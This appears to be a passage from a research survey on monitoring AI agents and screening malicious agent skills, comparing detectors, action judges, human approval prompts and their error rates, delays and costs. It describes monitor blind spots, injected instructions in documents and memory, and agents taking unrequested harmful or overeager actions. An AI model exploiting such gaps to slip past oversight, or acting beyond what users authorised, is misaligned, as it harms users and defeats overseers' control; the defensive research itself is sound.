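An agent may read customer records, save some of them in a working file and email a summary to a colleague outside the company. Each step can be reasonable on its own, but together they leak personal data if the summary includes the records. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor built for such cases. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used and whether the agent's actions can be undone. It then uses earlier runs of similar tasks to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

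They tested it on 72 recorded runs, 38 of which they had labelled as violations.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging one action at a time | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Same model with the three latest actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| Monitor of the whole history | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

The history monitor raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. But this success may not come from the history, because the monitor also receives the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks counted as violations, compared with 6 of the 157 technical ones. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without examining any actions, would have 97% recall and a 12% false-positive rate. The labels are also rough,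 since they don't depend on whether the agent removed personal details before it sent an email.

Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had limited how much it could disclose in total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made almost no difference (20 of 60). A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second agent never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

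A limit on a running total is a safety property, because a single step exceeds it. Such a limit can stop harm that builds up gradually, if someone can specify it in advance. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a similar rule caps the money an agent may send to any one recipient in a day. The monitor needs only a counter for each recipient and date.

To enforce other rules, a monitor has to follow data from step to step. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a protected file unless the agent has since rewritten it. The monitor can enforce this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. With a general shell, the monitor receives only the text of each command and can enforce the rule only approximately. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing defences have no common language for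 rules that span several steps, so developers have to rewrite the rules for each application. Separate tools and a shared rule language would both help, but the agent would lose some of the shell's flexibility.

Harm can also continue from one session to the next. If an agent saves a malicious rule in its long-term memory, the rule may reappear weeks later and look like trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues point out that tracking the source of data within one session does not cover this case. The monitor also has to check what the agent writes to memory and record where each entry came from.

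### Doubt about what the user authorised

A monitor with a complete record of an action may still be unable to determine whether the user wanted it. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat the sentence as part of the text if the user asked for a summary, but sending the report is correct if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sentence and any resulting email may be identical in both cases.

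People also disagree about such questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote each user request to make clear which source settles the disputed point. Two reviewers then checked 111 draft cases. They agreed on whether the request met this condition in only 84.7% of cases, but agreed on whether the outcome would be harmful in 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues revised or discarded the doubtful cases, but an action judge in real use has to decide them. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from such doubts.

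The most direct remedy is for the agent to ask the user. When Pandey and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately vague permission to share calendar details, it asked for clarification before using any tool. A useful question names the action, the recipient and the data, because a general "Continue?" still leaves it unclear what the user has approved. Users can also prevent some doubt by naming the recipient or the record the agent should rely on, but they cannot foresee every choice in a long task.

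### Actions that cannot be undone

Monitors that only report events, such as Elastic's detection rule and AgentSight, do not stop an agent from sending a confidential file. Their reports can help an investigator find out what happened and change a stolen password, but by then the data may already be gone.

A monitor can check irreversible actions before they happen, but some rules depend on later events. Ray considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor must either allow a payment and risk that the confirmation never comes, or block it and risk stopping a legitimate payment that would have been confirmed a moment later.

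A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives avoids this dilemma. An email agent could similarly keep messages in an outbox for a few minutes, giving a slower monitor or the user time to cancel them. Delays like these are practical only for actions that don't have to happen immediately.

Checking every action before it runs would slow the agent down, so auto mode and Argus skip the check for some low-risk actions, such as reading files. Reading a file changes nothing, but it can be the first step of a leak, so the monitor needs a record of what the agent has read when it evaluates a later upload.

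### When test results do not carry over

Developers often measure a monitor's error rates on recordings of agents running without it. Ray shows that these rates may change once the monitor starts to block actions, because the agent then tries other actions that may not appear in the recordings. A fair test has to run the agent and the monitor together. Error rates measured on harmless material may also change under attack, because hostile text that the agent reads can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

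## False alarms, delay and cost

Every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and every runtime check can delay the agent. The total burden of false alarms depends on how many harmless cases a detector examines for each attack, and published error rates do not account for that ratio.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious. When it is low, as in the first section's invented registry, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

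A detector's precision depends on the base rate as follows:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. When p is very small, F matters far more than R. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be.

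Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, which is about the share Liu and colleagues confirmed in two registries. The table applies the error rates of three detectors from earlier sections to this marketplace.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 35 | 100 | 26% |
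| Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox system | 85% | 8.3% | 136 | 8,300 | 1.6% |
| Sentry's scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per flagged skill, checking VirusTotal's alarms takes about 11 hours, the sandbox system's about 700 hours, and Sentry's almost 2,000 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work. VirusTotal flags the fewest skills of the three, but it misses 125 malicious ones.

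These rates come from different test sets, so the table is not a fair ranking. Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal and Sentry's scanner on thousands of skills, while Truong-Le and colleagues had only 60 harmless skills in their final test, 5 of which raised false alarms. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 18%, which would mean 3,000 to 18,000 false alarms in this marketplace. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) cautions against treating results from static files as interchangeable with results from full packages, skills tested while running, or scanners that use a language model.

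VirusTotal's results vary widely. It flagged none of the 91 malicious skills in *AgentTrap*, but *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that it marked 36.2% of the scanned ClawHub skills as suspicious. The 0.1% in the table comes from popular ClawHub skills that had already passed the marketplace's screening, so it may be far too low for new uploads.

A detector with 85% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14% for half of its alarms in this marketplace to be real. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on about 2,200 harmless skills, even if it raised no false alarms.

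### Sorting the alarms from a marketplace

Reviewers already struggle with the number of alarms. Researchers at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub but did not have time to review every skill that their detectors flagged (*Technical Report*, 2026).

One way to prioritize is to start with the skills that several detectors flag. Etteib and colleagues compared a model that judged only selected passages with one that read the whole skill. Reviewers found only 3 false alarms among the 133 skills that both flagged. The model that judged selected passages was alone in flagging 20 of the 27 total false alarms. These counts exclude offensive security tools and skills on which the reviewers disagreed.

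Scanners rarely agree on what to flag. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Reviewing only the skills that all five flag would save a lot of work, but would probably miss many attacks that some scanners cannot detect.

Holzbauer and colleagues also took skills that two scanners had flagged and had a language model compare each one with the rest of its project on GitHub. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the model provider could reuse earlier computation.

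This is strong evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but weak evidence that the other 2,872 cases were harmless. The method kept a case on the list only if the surrounding project looked suspicious, so it could miss a malicious skill in a project that looked ordinary. Two reviewers found nothing malicious in 18 flagged projects, but the sample is so small that up to about 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious.

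### False alarms during an agent's work

In Anthropic's test, the action judge in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls. Over 200 checked calls, this gives an average of 0.8 wrong blocks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

At the 8.5% rate of the judge's fast first stage, the same 200 calls would bring an average of 17 wrong blocks.

Errors are probably not independent. An agent that keeps using a command the judge wrongly blocks may be blocked several times in one session, while most other sessions have no blocks. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, correct or not. Many of those sessions may also have had far fewer than 200 checked calls.

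The judge's slower second stage prevents most of these interruptions. It allowed about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, but also about 11% of the real overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

How worthwhile this tradeoff is depends on how common dangerous calls are. If one checked call in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 7,800 wrong blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If one call in 100 is dangerous, it prevents only about 77. After a wrong block, the agent usually just has to retry once, while a missed action may delete a database, so an operator may reasonably accept more wrong blocks for tools that can do more damage.

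### Delay and price

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured several ways of checking text before it reaches an agent. Their system, also called CAITLYN, first checks the text against fixed patterns. If none matches, it sends the text to a language model in two parallel requests and flags the text if either answer is "malicious". The model returns only a verdict and a score, to save time.

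The table gives the ranges across four sets of attacks. The last column assumes that an agent waits for 200 checks, one after another.

| Check | Attacks caught | Time per check | Model fees per 1,000 checks | Delay for 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 0–9% | Under 0.001 s | None | Under 0.2 s |
| Small classifier | 15–96% | 0.05–0.07 s | None | 10–14 s |
| CAITLYN | 64–100% | 2.1–2.5 s | $0.31–0.36 | 7–8 min |
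| Single model judge | 50–100% | 3.7–5.0 s | $0.68–0.83 | 12–17 min |

For a single user, the delay is a bigger problem than the fees. Two hundred checks with CAITLYN cost about seven cents but add seven minutes of waiting. The delay also varies with how busy the model provider is. In another run, CAITLYN averaged 5.2 seconds per check and cost about $1 per 1,000 checks. In this comparison, CAITLYN was the only one of the four to raise false alarms, flagging 2.8% of harmless texts.

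CAITLYN's pattern stage can flag a text but cannot clear it, so all harmless text that passes the patterns still has to wait for the model. This limits the savings, because most text that an agent reads is harmless. Claude Code's judge avoids this problem because its fast stage can allow a call.

Total task time can be a misleading measure of the delay that security checks add. On one benchmark, the coding agent OpenCode averaged 11.7 seconds per task without protection and 7.2 seconds with CAITLYN. Liang and colleagues explain that blocking an attack early often ends a task before the agent calls more tools.

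Sandbox tests are much slower. If every run lasted the full 300 seconds Truong-Le and colleagues allowed, testing 100,000 skills would take 347 days on one machine. Their language-model system then took a median of 109 seconds per skill to analyse the evidence. At the speeds Chen and colleagues report, a pattern scanner would need about 12 minutes for the same number of skills, and a language model about 28 hours.

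More machines would shorten the wait for sandbox results but would not reduce the total computing time. This delay is easier to accept than one during use, because a marketplace tests each version of a skill once, before release, while a live check delays the agent every time it works.

### Blocking an action or reading a log afterwards

A blocking check can prevent harm, but its operator has to decide what happens when the check crashes or takes too long. By default, CAITLYN lets the text through in these cases so that the agent can keep working. Blocking the text is safer, but an outage at the model provider would then stop the agent.

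Reviewing logs afterwards hardly delays the agent. The reviewer can spend several minutes on a case, compare it with earlier sessions and consider later events, but cannot stop an upload that has already happened.

Logs can also improve later checks. CAITLYN has a slower component that tries to write new detection rules from attacks the live check missed, and tests each rule on attacks and harmless text before use. In one experiment, 59 of 77 attempts produced no acceptable rule. The whole process used about 2.18 million tokens, and Liang and colleagues kept four rules. In a separate experiment, four new rules raised recall from 16% to 30% on attacks that the component had not used to write them, while the false-positive rate stayed at 1.6%.

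An operator can use blocking checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and logs for actions that are easy to undo.

### Private data in the logs

Records that help an investigator can also expose the user's private data. A sandbox recording contains only dummy data, but the same recording on a developer's machine could contain client names, confidential file names and passwords typed into commands. Monitors that copy prompts before encryption, such as AgentSight and Argus, create a readable copy of text that would otherwise be protected on its way to the model. Anyone who steals these logs may get the data the monitor was supposed to protect.

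Checking text with a remote model raises a privacy problem even if the operator keeps no log, because the text has to go to the model's provider. A small classifier on the user's own machine avoids this, although it may miss more attacks.

Sharing records helps developers find new attacks. CAITLYN can send attack samples to a central service for review by security experts, but this feature is off by default. When Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it used only data from accounts whose holders had consented. Requiring consent protects other users, but those who consent may not be typical.

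An operator can also record less, such as only the destination and size of each upload. For the invoice skill, that record would show the unfamiliar server but not whether the request contained the credentials. Keeping the full content only for blocked calls would preserve some of this evidence, but not for attacks the monitor missed.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions. The user has more information about the task than any monitor, but frequent requests can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading carefully. Axelsson expected a similar problem with intrusion alarms. There were no experiments on computer security operators at the time, but studies in power stations, factories and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

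According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to some requests than to others. However, they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic tested whether people approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Each tester worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that acts as Claude Code's action judge.

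| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Letting either a tester or the classifier stop a command would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

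The setting was artificial because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose from a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the study when it announced that the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The study did not compare how often testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to suggest that routine approval prompts are weak protection.

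Anthropic's study of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. It covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

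Careful human review may still be useful, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Limiting approval requests to such cases may help people stay attentive, although the tester study did not evaluate this.

### Ordering the checks

A check that takes little compute can reduce the work of later checks by rejecting cases that are almost certainly malicious or clearing those that are almost certainly harmless. VirusTotal raised few false alarms in Guo and colleagues' test but missed many malicious skills, so it is suited to rejecting skills but not to clearing them.

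Chen and colleagues suggest running their pattern-based scanner, SkillsMetric, on every skill and sending about 2% of them to a language model. They estimate this would cost about one-fiftieth as much as running the model on all of them. But the model would not check any malicious skill that the scanner had cleared. SkillsMetric's recall is 62.4%, so only about 100 of the 160 malicious skills in the hypothetical marketplace would reach the model.

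If two checks must both flag a skill and their errors are independent, their rates multiply:

R = R₁ × R₂ and F = F₁ × F₂

The table uses these formulas to estimate the effect of different first checks before Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox system.

| First check | Skills sent to the sandbox | Malicious skills found | False alarms left for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 136 | 8,300 |
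| Sentry's scanner | 23,600 | 134 | 1,950 |
| SkillsMetric, passing on 2% | 2,000 | 85 | 160 |

Sentry's scanner raises too many false alarms to be used for final decisions, but it works well as a first filter. It would reduce the sandbox's work by about three-quarters, and only two or three more malicious skills would get through. SkillsMetric would reduce the work much further, but would let through about 50 more malicious skills. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the two checks' errors are independent, which is unlikely because both can flag legitimate security tools.

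A marketplace could therefore reject known malware by signature, have a language model read everything else, run the flagged skills in a sandbox and leave the remaining alarms to human reviewers. At runtime, fixed rules can immediately block forbidden actions and allow those that cannot do harm. A fast model can check the rest, a slower one can recheck what it flags, and the user can decide the few cases with serious consequences.

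The operator also needs to test some of the cases that the early checks clear, because a missed attack raises no alarm. The low base rate means that this also takes many tests. In the SkillsMetric example, about 60 malicious skills would remain among the 98,000 cleared. A random sample of 1,000 cleared skills would contain only 0.6 malicious ones on average, so it could easily contain none.
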